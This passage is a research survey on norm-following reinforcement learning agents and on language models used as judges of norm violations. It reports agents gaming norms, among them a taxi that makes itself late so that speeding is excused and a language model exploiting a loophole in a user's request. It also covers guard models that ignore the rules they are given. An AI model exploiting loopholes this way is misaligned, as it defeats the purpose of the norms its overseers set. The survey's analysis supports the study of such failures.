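In 2024 the group found its penalties by trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, replaced this with an algorithm. ("MORL" stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning.) Engineers rank the norms, and each norm i gets its own Q-values, Qᵢ, which count its expected violations as negative numbers. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

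Q_R + r₁Q₁ + r₂Q₂ + …

where rᵢ is the penalty for violating norm i. A program computes the penalties before training:

1. It finds the policies that would be best under some combination of positive penalties.
2. From these, it picks the one with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, using the next norm to break ties, and so on down to the reward.
3. It calculates the smallest penalties that make this policy's weighted total higher than that of every other policy.

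The group tested this on a merchant with two norms, which were to reach the market before sunset and, with lower priority, to avoid dangerous areas. With only the second norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid and went around the next, even though the route through that area had more resources. The program set penalties of 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm has the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant is already rewarded for reaching the market. A computed penalty measures how much discouragement the agent needs, which can differ from how serious the violation is.

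The paper proves three main results:

- If every state has an action that is optimal for all the norms at once, some policy minimises the expected discounted violations of every norm.
- If norms conflict but engineers have ranked them all, some policy minimises violations in that order.
- Any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties follows the ranking.

All three concern discounted violations and assume that the labels and formulas are right. The third applies only to an agent that has learned an optimal policy, and Q-learning can be expected to find one only in small worlds. The agent can learn without knowing the transition probabilities, but computing the penalties requires them.

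That computation also takes a lot of time and memory. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare grows exponentially with the number of states. The sunset example, with two norms on a small map, took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

Separate Q-values allow engineers to suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero, and to restore it later. In a test, a permission to extract wood came into force after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, extracted wood from the second, and then obeyed the ban again. Engineers may have to recalculate the penalties after such a change, but they can skip the step that takes the most computation. This method doesn't work for a norm the agent has never trained with. The stored Q-values also describe how the agent behaved under the old penalties, so they may be poor estimates after a large change.

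### Pac-Man with neural networks

In July 2026, Neufeld and colleagues published a version for environments with too many states to list in a table. It uses two standard learning algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). DQN estimates Q-values with a neural network, while PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and limits how far each update can change them. Both receive the automata's states as extra inputs.

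The maze is 5 by 18 cells and has 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts per game, and the maximum score is 1,795. Besides the vegan and vegetarian norms, the study uses two that are harder to learn. "Hungry" is an achievement obligation to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. "Penalty" is a contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. "Hungry" conflicts with the vegan norm and takes priority over it, so the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost.

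The 2025 algorithm can't handle a world of this size, so the researchers searched for good penalties instead. For each norm base, a program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. It trained five agents with each and scored them by

ζ = average score / maximum score + Σ b^w(i) · (1 − average violations of norm i / maximum violations of norm i)

Here w(i) is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms, and b sets how much more each rank counts than the one below. Norms can share a rank. The researchers used b = 10, and the search produced a penalty of 1,637 for the vegan norm. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core, so a search that trains each agent for that long needs about 2,500 core-hours.

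The researchers then trained 20 new agents for each setting and tested each one over 10,000 games. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for DQN and the second for PPO:

| Norm base | Games violating "hungry" | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (counting all ghosts) | 65% / 73% | 3.71 / 3.64 | 84% / 85% | 1,490 / 1,498 |
| Vegan | – | 0.009 / 0.005 | 93% / 89% | 869 / 839 |
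| Vegetarian | – | 0.053 / 0.024 | 90% / 88% | 1,214 / 963 |
| Hungry | 12% / 6% | – | 82% / 83% | 1,438 / 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | 41% / 4% | 0.09 / 1.03 | 18% / 82% | 44 / 909 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | 17% / 5% | 0.21 / 0.40 | 89% / 86% | 1,223 / 1,194 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | 12% / 3% | 0.86 / 1.10 | 77% / 90% | 856 / 1,030 |

The PPO agent handled the conflict between "hungry" and the vegan norm well. It ate almost exactly one ghost per game, and more than one in only 5.6% of games. When the norm base required it to stand still afterwards, it nearly always did.

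The DQN agents did badly on the same conflict, and their results show that when a deadline depends on an agent's own progress, the agent can avoid a violation by making none. They violated "hungry" in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In the other half, they neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points, so the deadline never arrived and the automaton recorded no violation. The agents may simply have played badly in these games.

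On the vegan norm, both algorithms did better than the two planning methods *OFTEN-DEEPRL* compared, which ate 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts per game. The vegetarian results are less clear. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* ate 0.03 forbidden ghosts per game and scored 1,139. PPO ate slightly fewer but scored much lower, while DQN scored higher but ate more. PPO also ate only 0.73 of the permitted blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.90 for DQN, probably because it had trouble distinguishing the ghosts. The planning methods used less training data, but restraining bolts don't need a model of the environment.

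The researchers also trained DQN agents on images of the game. These agents ate only 0.0009 ghosts per game under the vegan norm, but 0.10 orange ghosts per game under the vegetarian norm, since scared ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to distinguish. Under the "hungry" norm alone, the agents violated the norm in 14% of games and won 65%. Training failed on the norm bases that combined "hungry" with other norms. The penalty for eating a ghost comes at once, but the penalty for not eating one comes long after the moves that caused it. In the image tests, the game still supplied correct labels to the automata. Neufeld and colleagues expect that labels recognised from images would cause false and missed penalties.

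### The case against strict priority

The 2025 method ranks norms strictly, as lexicographic selection does. Neufeld and colleagues now argue that strict ranking fails when a serious violation is always possible. Suppose a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. Because only staying in the garage avoids all risk of a collision, the car would never leave, however small the risk and however many lower-ranked norms it neglects by not driving.

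Neufeld's earlier Pac-Man agent, which never left its starting position, had the same problem. Schiehl (2023) reported a failure that looks similar but is weaker evidence. Schiehl trained neural networks with a nearly strict ranking of norms above reward. In a tiny maze, five agents ate only six ghosts in 5,000 games. In the regular maze, an agent won 3% of its 1,000 games and ate 1,188 ghosts. But an ordinary network without norms won only 17% of its games there, so the training itself may have caused the failure.

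The score ζ weights the norms instead of ranking them strictly. In the hungry and vegetarian norm base, "hungry" has a weight of 100 and the vegetarian norm a weight of 10. A game allows at most one violation of "hungry" and two of the vegetarian norm. Violating "hungry" in one more game out of 100 therefore changes the score as much as eating 0.2 more orange ghosts per game. Raising b brings the score closer to strict priority. When Neufeld and colleagues raised it, violations of "hungry" fell only slightly, while violations of the vegetarian norm rose a lot.

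The search for penalties is not very precise, however. With a second set of penalties that the study reports for this norm base, the DQN agents violated "hungry" in 8% of games instead of 17%, and ate 0.05 orange ghosts per game instead of 0.21. So the first set was far from the best available by the study's own measure.

Loosening the ranking also brings back the trade-offs between norms that strict priority was meant to avoid, and someone has to choose b. For cars this seems unavoidable, since people who drive also accept a small risk of a crash. Designers can reduce the problem by giving the highest rank to rules about conduct, such as keeping a safe distance, because a car can usually obey them.

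*Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) presents a version of the restraining bolt that treats norms as expressions of human values and allows a violation when those values justify it. It is meant for circumstances that the norm base's designers did not foresee, where neither a ranking nor a written exception applies.

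## Agents that bring about exceptions to escape a norm

In version B of Alcaraz's taxi grid, the taxi reached the maximum score partly by making itself late. Under the norm base, speeding is excused when the taxi is late, and the taxi counts as late whenever it has a passenger on board in the evening. It lost no points by waiting while empty, so it delayed the pick-up until the evening and then drove fast, and the supervisor recorded no violation. Its score of 140.5 is consistent with nine fast moves, which lose 4.5 points in total, whereas nine slow moves would have lost 9.

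Alcaraz gives a second example from Pac-Man. A norm base forbids eating ghosts, but lets Pac-Man eat an orange ghost in self-defence when the ghost is right next to it. Since ghosts are worth points, Pac-Man has a reason to walk up to the orange one, but the thesis doesn't report how often it did.

An agent may bring about an exception to a norm in order to escape it. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls this norm avoidance. The agent follows the formal rules but uses a loophole to get around their purpose.

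### What counts as avoidance

Alcaraz's thesis defines norm avoidance for a single step, in which an agent in one state takes an action and arrives in another. The step is norm avoidance if an exception defeats the norm, the agent doesn't comply with it, and the agent lacks a good excuse for relying on the exception. The definition allows for two excuses:

- Something external defeated the norm, and the agent can't reach its goal by a route that complies with it.
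- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant route to one of its goals, and no compliant route to that goal would have left the norm in force.

As worded, the definition requires both excuses. A car that drives on the pavement because a fallen tree blocks the only road would then be in the wrong, although Alcaraz considers this correct behaviour. The thesis's test cases make more sense if either excuse is enough, provided the agent resumes complying with the norm when it still can.

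The taxi has neither excuse, because it caused its own lateness and could have delivered the passenger slowly. A car can also needlessly avoid a norm by using an exception it did not cause. For example, it might drive on the pavement because a tree blocks the road, even though a side street leads to the same place.

An agent that avoids a norm by bringing about an exception doesn't violate the norm, so the verdict is 0. Training on verdicts therefore doesn't discourage norm avoidance. Lexicographic selection even encourages it, since the agent looks for the most rewarding behaviour among those without violations.

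Alcaraz also separates norm avoidance from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote but fails at what they wanted. The taxi delivered its passenger, and only the way it did so was wrong. But this distinction is weak for an agent that learns from verdicts, because the verdicts are a numerical stand-in for what the people who wrote the norms wanted, and the taxi scored perfectly on them.

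An agent that uses an exception legitimately can behave just like one that brings it about to escape a norm. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, dog adoptions rose worldwide, partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks. Alcaraz sees no problem with people who already had a dog or who wanted one anyway.

In *Disobedience in normative multi-agent systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which an agent that intentionally breaks a norm for a good reason still commits a breach. The institution records the breach, then waives the penalty if the agent's justification is relevant, fits its account of events and doesn't conflict with reliable evidence. For example, it would waive the penalty for a taxi that speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency, but not for one that speeds because the road is empty. The records would show if a taxi speeds every evening.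 However, the taxi that waited on purpose could truthfully say "I was late", so someone would have to check why it was late. Slavkovik and colleagues haven't tested this conceptual design in a working system.

### Responsibility for an exception

To detect avoidance, an agent has to know whether it caused the exception. Alcaraz's agent learns another set of Q-values for this, Q_D, which estimate whether each norm will be defeated. A value of 0 means that it won't be, and −1 means that it certainly will. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for norm n towards

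min( D, max Q_D(s′, a′, n) )

where D is −1 if the norm is defeated in this step and 0 if not, and the maximum is over the actions available next. The agent takes the lower of the two numbers instead of adding them up, because an exception can last for many steps. With a sum, a long drive under one exception would look worse than a short one.

The agent is responsible for the defeat of a norm if it takes action a when some other available action x would have made the defeat less likely:

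Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

It stores this for later steps. If a tree blocks the only road, every action has a value of −1, so the car isn't responsible.

One of Alcaraz's examples is a driverless tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. Suppose leaving a stop on time has a Q_D of −0.1, because traffic might still delay the tram, and waiting for more passengers has a Q_D of −0.9. The tram is responsible for being late if it waits, but not if it leaves on time and gets stuck in traffic.

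Suppose the tram waits at a red signal. Running the signal would have made lateness less likely, so by this formula the tram is responsible for its delay. The same is true if it waits for a wheelchair user to board. The formula compares an action with every alternative, including forbidden ones, and ignores the agent's reasons. If it compared the action only with alternatives that violate no norm, the tram would not be responsible for waiting at the signal, but it might still be responsible for waiting for the passenger. The formula also treats responsibility as all or nothing, so a Q_D of −0.11 instead of −0.10 makes the agent fully responsible, and unfinished learning can easily produce a difference of that size.

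In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define blame as a matter of degree. They compare the action with each alternative and take the highest result:

blame = increase in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The larger N is, the less costs matter. In the tram example, waiting raises the probability of lateness by 0.8. If leaving on time had no extra cost, the blame is 0.8. If the only alternative was to run a red signal, at a cost of 90 with N = 100, the blame is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Including costs in this way matches most people's judgement better, but someone has to set them.

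Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow the judge to use the probabilities an agent should have known, so a doctor who didn't read the warnings about a drug can't plead ignorance. Alcaraz's formula instead uses the agent's own estimates, so a badly trained agent may count as not responsible because it never learned what its actions lead to.

### Three remedies

Alcaraz proposes three ways to discourage avoidance. Each is a lexicographic selection with additional criteria between violations and reward:

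| Rank | Lex | Lex-C ("compliant") | Lex-O ("opportunist") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewest violations | Fewest violations | Fewest violations |
| 2 | Least non-compliance under exceptions the agent caused | Same as Lex | Same as Lex, but forgiven if the exception arose on the way to another goal |
| 3 | Most reward | Most goals reached | Most goals reached |
| 4 | – | Least non-compliance of any kind | Least non-compliance of any kind |
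| 5 | – | Most reward | Most reward |

Under Lex, an agent gains nothing by creating an exception, because it would rather lose reward than use one it created. But it can use any exception it didn't cause, even when there is a compliant route. Under Lex-C, the agent instead prefers the most compliant of the routes that reach the goal. Goals still rank above general compliance, so a car can drive around the fallen tree if there is no other way.

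Lex-O adds some tolerance for agents that had another reason to act. It allows an exception the agent caused if the earlier action was among the best for reaching some goal, kept violations to a minimum, and didn't commit the agent to using an exception it had caused. A tram that waits for a wheelchair user could speed up afterwards if it had no compliant way to make up the time, but only if the designers had listed helping passengers to board as a goal.

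Lex is the only one of the three that doesn't need a list of goals. All three need extra training, because an agent can't learn the values for the second criterion until it has learned which norms its actions defeat. All three also rank reward last, so they may produce an agent like the car Neufeld and colleagues describe, which never leaves its garage. Alcaraz suggests adding a tolerance margin for uncertain environments.

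### Six small tests

Alcaraz's test cases vary three factors: whether the agent defeats the norm itself, whether there is a compliant route to its goal, and whether it has a second goal that would defeat the norm along the way. This gives eight combinations, two of which are impossible because an external cause has already defeated the norm. The remaining six are:

| Case | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
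|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A car's only road is blocked | Drive on the pavement | right | right | right | right |
| 2. The road is blocked, but there is a longer way round | Take the longer way | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 3. A household takes too little shared energy so that it may buy more | Take the full amount and buy nothing | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4. It takes less in order to share with neighbours | Share, then buy | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
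| 5. A tram could wait for extra passengers, then speed | Leave on time | wrong | right | right | right |
| 6. The stop is so busy that serving it is a second goal | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | wrong | right | right | right |

The policy that only maximises reward is right in one case, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six.

Case 4 shows how the policies differ. A household may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than it needs from a shared pool. Its goals are to store energy for later and to help its neighbours. The main options compare like this, with violations and non-compliance as negative numbers:

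| Option | Violations | Non-compliance under its own exception | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the full amount, buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the full amount, buy anyway | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take less, share, buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Take less, share, then buy | 0 | −1 (forgiven by Lex-O) | 2 |

The reward-only policy takes the full amount and buys anyway, which plainly violates the norm. Lex rules this out, then rules out buying after sharing because the household caused the exception itself. Of the two remaining options, it picks sharing without buying, which earns more reward. Lex-C makes the same choice because sharing reaches a goal. Lex-O allows the exception, since taking less was the best way to help the neighbours and didn't force the household to buy anything. Both sharing options are then acceptable, and the household shares and buys because this reaches two goals.

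These results are weak evidence about real agents. Each case has only a few states, and the outcome of every action is certain. Alcaraz and colleagues also decided which answers were correct, and the cases vary the same factors that the definition and remedies are built on. The tests therefore show that the remedies do what their designers intended. Where a policy ranked two paths equally, Alcaraz reported the worse one, which makes the comparison stricter. The thesis acknowledges that people may disagree about case 4, and recommends Lex-C to anyone who thinks the household shouldn't buy. It doesn't apply the remedies to the taxi that waited for the evening.

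### Would better norms solve the problem?

A designer could close the taxi's loophole by adding one argument, "waited without a passenger", that attacks "late". The speed limit would then stay in force for a taxi that dawdled. Chaput stopped agents from hoarding energy in much the same way. Adding an argument takes less work than training several more sets of Q-values, and anyone can read the new rule.

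Alcaraz replies that changing the rules to remove every opportunity for avoidance may be neither possible nor fair. A law that stopped people from getting a dog just to leave the house would probably also stop people who love dogs from getting one. Alcaraz prefers to change how artificial agents choose. These agents have no right to use a loophole, so designers can hold them to a higher standard than the law sets for people.

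The taxi example is another reason not to rely on better norms alone. Versions A and B have the same norms, but an empty taxi loses points for waiting in A and not in B. This change to the reward made the exception worth exploiting, so designers can't find every loophole by reading the norms. They would have to train the agent, look for suspicious use of exceptions, and repeat this whenever the task changes. A log that records defeated norms separately would help them.

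### The letter and the spirit

Lex-O can't distinguish a household that shares energy out of kindness from one that shares a little only to be allowed to buy, because both take the same steps and reach the same goals. To tell them apart, a supervisor would need information about what each household was trying to do.

Alcaraz argues that artificial agents can't have insincere or instrumental intentions. The taxi can't lie about its motives, but it did wait so that it could drive fast. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a test for this kind of intention. Suppose an outcome were going to happen whatever the agent did. If some other action would then be at least as good for the agent, it acted in order to affect that outcome. If everyone could go out during a lockdown, a dog lover would still adopt a dog, but someone who only wanted to go out would have no reason to adopt one. If the speed limit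 were lifted all day, the taxi could collect its passenger at once and score just as well.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly counts an outcome as intended if it is useful for reaching an intended goal and excludes accidental side effects. By this standard, the taxi intended to defeat the speed limit, while the tram that stopped for a wheelchair user did not.

It is less clear whether a Q-learning agent can intend anything, since it has no model of its world and doesn't plan. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a legal definition of intent, under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning, and being rewarded for an outcome could count as wanting it. The paper concedes that "belief" may be too strong a word for what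 such an agent has.

A supervisor can look for evidence of purpose without settling that question. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a score for how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests that it was aiming for an outcome, taking into account how much the agent could influence that outcome. When there is little evidence, the method generates alternative versions of the events. In the taxi grid, an operator could do this with labels like those in version C, by switching the speed limit off from the start and checking whether the taxi still waits. Alcaraz didn't try this. The test wouldn't work on a taxi trained without such labels, because its learned values would stay the same and it would go on waiting.

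Even perfect knowledge of an agent's intentions wouldn't reveal the purpose of a norm. A taxi that is late through no fault of its own and speeds past a school hasn't avoided the speed limit by Alcaraz's definition, but it has still ignored the limit's purpose. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue that the spirit of a norm often eludes rigid interpretation and that data-driven techniques such as reinforcement learning can't capture it on their own, so they want to combine learning with common-sense inference. Alcaraz's remedies address the narrower problem of agents misusing exceptions that someone has already written down.

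An agent can also understand the spirit of a request and ignore it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told language models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible, but to comply with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, although when asked, it always correctly answered that the user wanted more than one. It typically gave one even when it had 10,000. Several other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generally gave more. The instructions deliberately set up a conflict, and these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But they show that a supervisor can't assume an agent will respect a norm's purpose just because the agent can state that purpose.

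### Exceptions that agents create for each other

Alcaraz's remedies apply only when an agent causes its own exception. Suppose taxis may drive on the pavement when the road is blocked. One taxi stops across a narrow street, and another drives around it on the pavement. Later they swap roles. The taxi on the pavement isn't responsible for the exception, because the cause is external. If that taxi has no other route, even Lex-O approves. Alcaraz leaves this problem for future work and warns that a supervisor observing only one agent could miss it.

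Agents can bring about an exception together without having an agreement. If taxis may use the bus lane when the main road is congested, 50 empty taxis could create the exception by crawling along the main road. The road would still be congested if one of them left, so none of them is responsible for the exception. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same difficulty with fishermen who together exhaust a fishery. If each fisherman has good reason to expect the others to overfish, his blame can be well below an equal share. When Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat the fishermen as a single agent, its blame is close to 1, because together the fishermen could have saved the fish. The paper leaves open how to divide that blame among the individuals.

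A supervisor could calculate responsibility for the taxis as a group in the same way, by comparing what they did with what they could have done together. But in Alcaraz's grid, where each taxi has eight actions, ten taxis have more than a billion joint actions at every step. The supervisor would also need to observe every taxi. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the language model that judges violations receives the recent actions of one agent at a time and is instructed to make no assumptions about the broader context, so it could not detect that the taxi blocking the street and the taxi on the pavement were taking turns.

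## Language models as judges of norm violations

The supervisors described so far work with symbols, so someone has to write every norm, label and exception in a form that a program can process. Alcaraz warns that this could drastically limit where they are practical. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, can take the norm as an ordinary sentence. A designer could give it the rule "taxis may stop on the road to let customers in or out, unless there is parking nearby", add a description of the street, and ask whether the taxi broke the rule. The designer doesn't have to define "nearby" as a set distance, such as 40 metres, and the model's answer can take into account details such as a passenger being on crutches.

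The drawback of using a language model as the judge is that its verdict does not come with a proof. An engineer can check every step of a theorem prover's derivation, but a language model's explanation may not match how it reached its verdict. Rewording the same facts may also change the verdict. People therefore have to measure how reliable such a judge is.

### Early text classifiers

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which Goofus misbehaves and Gallant sets a good example. The classifier takes a sentence describing an action and outputs two scores, one for acceptable and one for unacceptable. Some agents received the task reward multiplied by these scores, while another used the scores to re-rank its available actions at every step.

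In one text-based world, a superhero had to stop a bank robbery, and violence was quicker than the peaceful route. Agents with multiplied rewards almost always took the peaceful route. In another world, set in a post office where helping customers earned nothing, the same agents hardly ever helped, probably because a reward of zero stays zero whatever the multiplier. The re-ranking agent helped far more often, but earned only about 40% of the highest score observed.

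The verdicts also depended on wording. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action. With one of the three sets of descriptions, the classifier gave some actions the opposite of the correct verdict, and the agent learned a mixture of good and bad behaviour. On average across the descriptions, the classifier leaned towards "acceptable" for shooting the robbers and "unacceptable" for going south.

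Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, used a much larger model, Delphi, trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Delphi was too slow to run at every step of a game, so they used its judgements to train a model about a hundredth of its size to propose actions. Examples that Delphi rated as bad counted for less in this training, so the small model tended not to propose such actions. The agent then chose among the proposals by reward. Across 25 text adventure games, it behaved harmfully 25% less often than agents built with earlier methods and scored 4% better.

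When crowd workers judged whether actions in 210 scenes from the games were good or bad, they agreed with the labels that defined "harmful" only 67% of the time. Neither system had a norm base, so neither could report which norm an action violated.

### Turning policy documents into rules

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, built a supervisor that does name the norm. It watches web agents, which are language models that operate websites for a user. Its norms come from documents such as a company handbook or the EU's AI Act, which it prepares in four steps:

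1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, extracts each policy along with its definitions, scope and source.
2. GPT-4o translates the policies into temporal formulas made of simple statements that are either true or false.
3. It splits up vague or compound rules and merges duplicates. Experts can then correct the result.
4. A program groups the rules by the action they concern and learns a weight for each rule from labelled examples.

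When the agent acts, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action. It uses searches and smaller models to find out which statements are true, then checks each rule formally and lists the violated ones. For the overall verdict, it adds up the weights of the rules that acting would satisfy (W₁) and of those that refraining would satisfy (W₀):

P(act) = e^W₁ / (e^W₁ + e^W₀)

ShieldAgent allows the action if P(act) exceeds P(refrain) by at least a margin ε. Suppose a ban on the action has a weight of 2 and a duty to perform it has a weight of 3. P(act) is then 0.73 and P(refrain) is 0.27, so if ε is small, ShieldAgent allows the action even though it violates the ban. The weights work like priorities between norms, but they come from data, so nobody has to decide that the duty matters more.

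Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on about 3,000 recorded runs in six web environments, many of them runs in which attackers had made the agent violate a policy. They compared it with giving GPT-4o the whole policy in one go and with asking GPT-4o about each rule in turn. These are averages over two types of attack:

| Method | Right verdict | False alarms | Violated rules found | GPT-4o queries | Seconds per run |
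|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy at once | 75% | 7% | 32% | 1 | 6.5 |
| Each rule in turn | 82% | 17% | 72% | 29 | 78 |
| ShieldAgent | 91% | 5% | 90% | 10 | 32 |

When given the whole policy at once, GPT-4o got three in four verdicts right but found less than a third of the violated rules. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the judge has identified the right norm. ShieldAgent found most of the violated rules, although this measure doesn't account for any rules it wrongly listed as violated.

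Chen and colleagues also had ShieldAgent give feedback to an agent as it worked. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 23% to 51%. About half the successes still broke a rule, so detecting violations in recordings was easier than preventing them. ShieldAgent is also slow compared with the Vienna group's theorem prover, which needed about a millisecond to check a Pac-Man position but had far fewer rules to apply.

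### Reading the policy at run time

Guard models are language models trained to judge the inputs, outputs or actions of other AI systems. Many use a fixed list of harms, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads whatever policy a user supplies, reasons about it in text and outputs a label. An organisation can therefore change its norms by editing a document. Anyone can download the model, which comes in two sizes.

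OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which models applied several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, while GPT-5, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%. The report warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that the safeguard model's written reasoning may contain invented content, including rules that differ from the policy it was given.

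Reasoning about every message takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how the company limits this when using Safety Reasoner, its internal version of the model. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and only that content goes to Safety Reasoner, which is slower. This works well for norms tied to a recognisable topic. It would work less well for a norm such as "never offer a refund before checking the customer's identity", because a message that breaks it looks harmless.

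*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent guard model that identifies which rules an agent broke. The model receives a policy of up to 100 numbered rules and a record of the user's requests, the agent's actions and the results. It writes a short analysis, then the numbers of the violated rules or a marker for "none". The wording of a rule matters because a failed attempt to delete a file violates a ban on attempting deletion but not a ban on completing it.

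Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard on 10,939 examples. Some were variants of a case that changed only a permission, threshold or exception in the policy, while others kept the policy and changed what the agent did. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for exactly the right list of violations, less for a partly right list, and −1 for an unusable answer. The reward didn't depend on whether the written analysis was true.

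On 1,000 test cases, the largest version of AdaGuard gave the right verdict in 89.5% and exactly the right list in 77.1%. GPT-5.2, a general model from OpenAI, scored 76.1% and 52.7%. GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the violations but, by its published scores, also flagged about 42% of the compliant cases, so a filter built on it would repeatedly interrupt a well-behaved agent. AdaGuard flagged only about 3% of the compliant cases but missed 18% of the violations.

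On DynaBench, a test set from another group, GPT-5.2 gave the right verdict 83% of the time and AdaGuard 77%. AdaGuard's lead on the first test may therefore be partly due to training on examples from the same source as that test.

### Exceptions in long policies

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested whether models can find every violated rule when rules depend on each other. They paired 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot with policies at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, each rule stands alone. The second level adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that make one stricter. The third has the same kinds of rules but expresses them in invented concepts, so that a model can't fall back on what it already knows about safety. The table shows how often models produced exactly the right list:

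| Judge | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| The same, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual rules, because one mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. The average policy also grows from 16 rules at the first level to 29 at the second and 33 at the third. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5.5's scores would correspond to judging about 96% of individual rules correctly at the first two levels and 94% at the third, so its drop from the first level to the second could come largely from the longer policies. Some apparent mistakes may also be errors in the labels, which three language models decided by majority vote. Experts who checked a sample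 of the labels agreed with over 90% of them.

The exceptions clearly were a problem for gpt-oss-safeguard. It did far better when Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant exceptions. Alcaraz's judge similarly uses a separate argument graph for each norm. But someone first has to work out which exceptions belong to which rule, and the judge needs a separate query for each one.

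At the second level, most models made more mistakes on exceptions than on anything else. A common mistake was to apply an exception because of a single phrase, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't hold. In the taxi example, this would mean excusing any stop as soon as the word "taxi" appears, without checking for a parking lot. With separate rules, models sometimes took a statement as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it.

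An earlier benchmark, *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), found that even the best models tested were often inconsistent in simpler inferences, such as concluding that a taxi that must stop is permitted to stop. Negation was particularly hard for them.

### Does the verdict depend on the rule?

A judge could score well without using the norm if violations simply sound bad. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, checked for this by deleting the rule, shuffling it or replacing it with one from another field. The accuracy of the fast detectors they tested didn't change, a result they call rule blindness. Some guard models are unavoidably rule-blind because they have a fixed list of harms and never receive the rule.

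Latent Policy Guard, a model designed to read a supplied policy, correctly cited the position of the relevant clause in 91–95% of cases. But when Sadhu and colleagues replaced that clause with one that permitted the same behaviour, the model changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. Someone who sees the right clause cited in a report therefore can't assume that it led to the verdict.

To rule out shortcuts, they built groups of four cases by crossing two rules with two scenarios. For example, one rule could require a company to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90 days, while one company keeps its data for 30 days and another for 400. Each company violates exactly one of the rules. A judge that ignores the rule gives each company the same verdict under both rules, so it cannot get all four cases right. Random guessing would get all four right in 6.25% of groups.

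Latent Policy Guard got 1% of the groups completely right. A general language model got none when it had to answer immediately, but got 74% of a sample of 40 groups when it could reason step by step. This suggests that designers who choose a fast guard to save time may get one that doesn't apply their norms. The sample is small and involved only one prompt, so it doesn't prove that written reasoning is necessary.

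Rule blindness also casts doubt on some benchmarks. Sadhu and colleagues found that a program that only counts words and never sees the policy could separate violations from compliant cases almost perfectly on DynaBench and quite well on SafePyramid. Exact lists of violated rules are better evidence, because a judge can't produce them without at least looking at the policy. Before using a judge, a designer can also reverse a norm and see whether the verdicts reverse too, which is the most direct test.

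### Unwritten norms and missing facts

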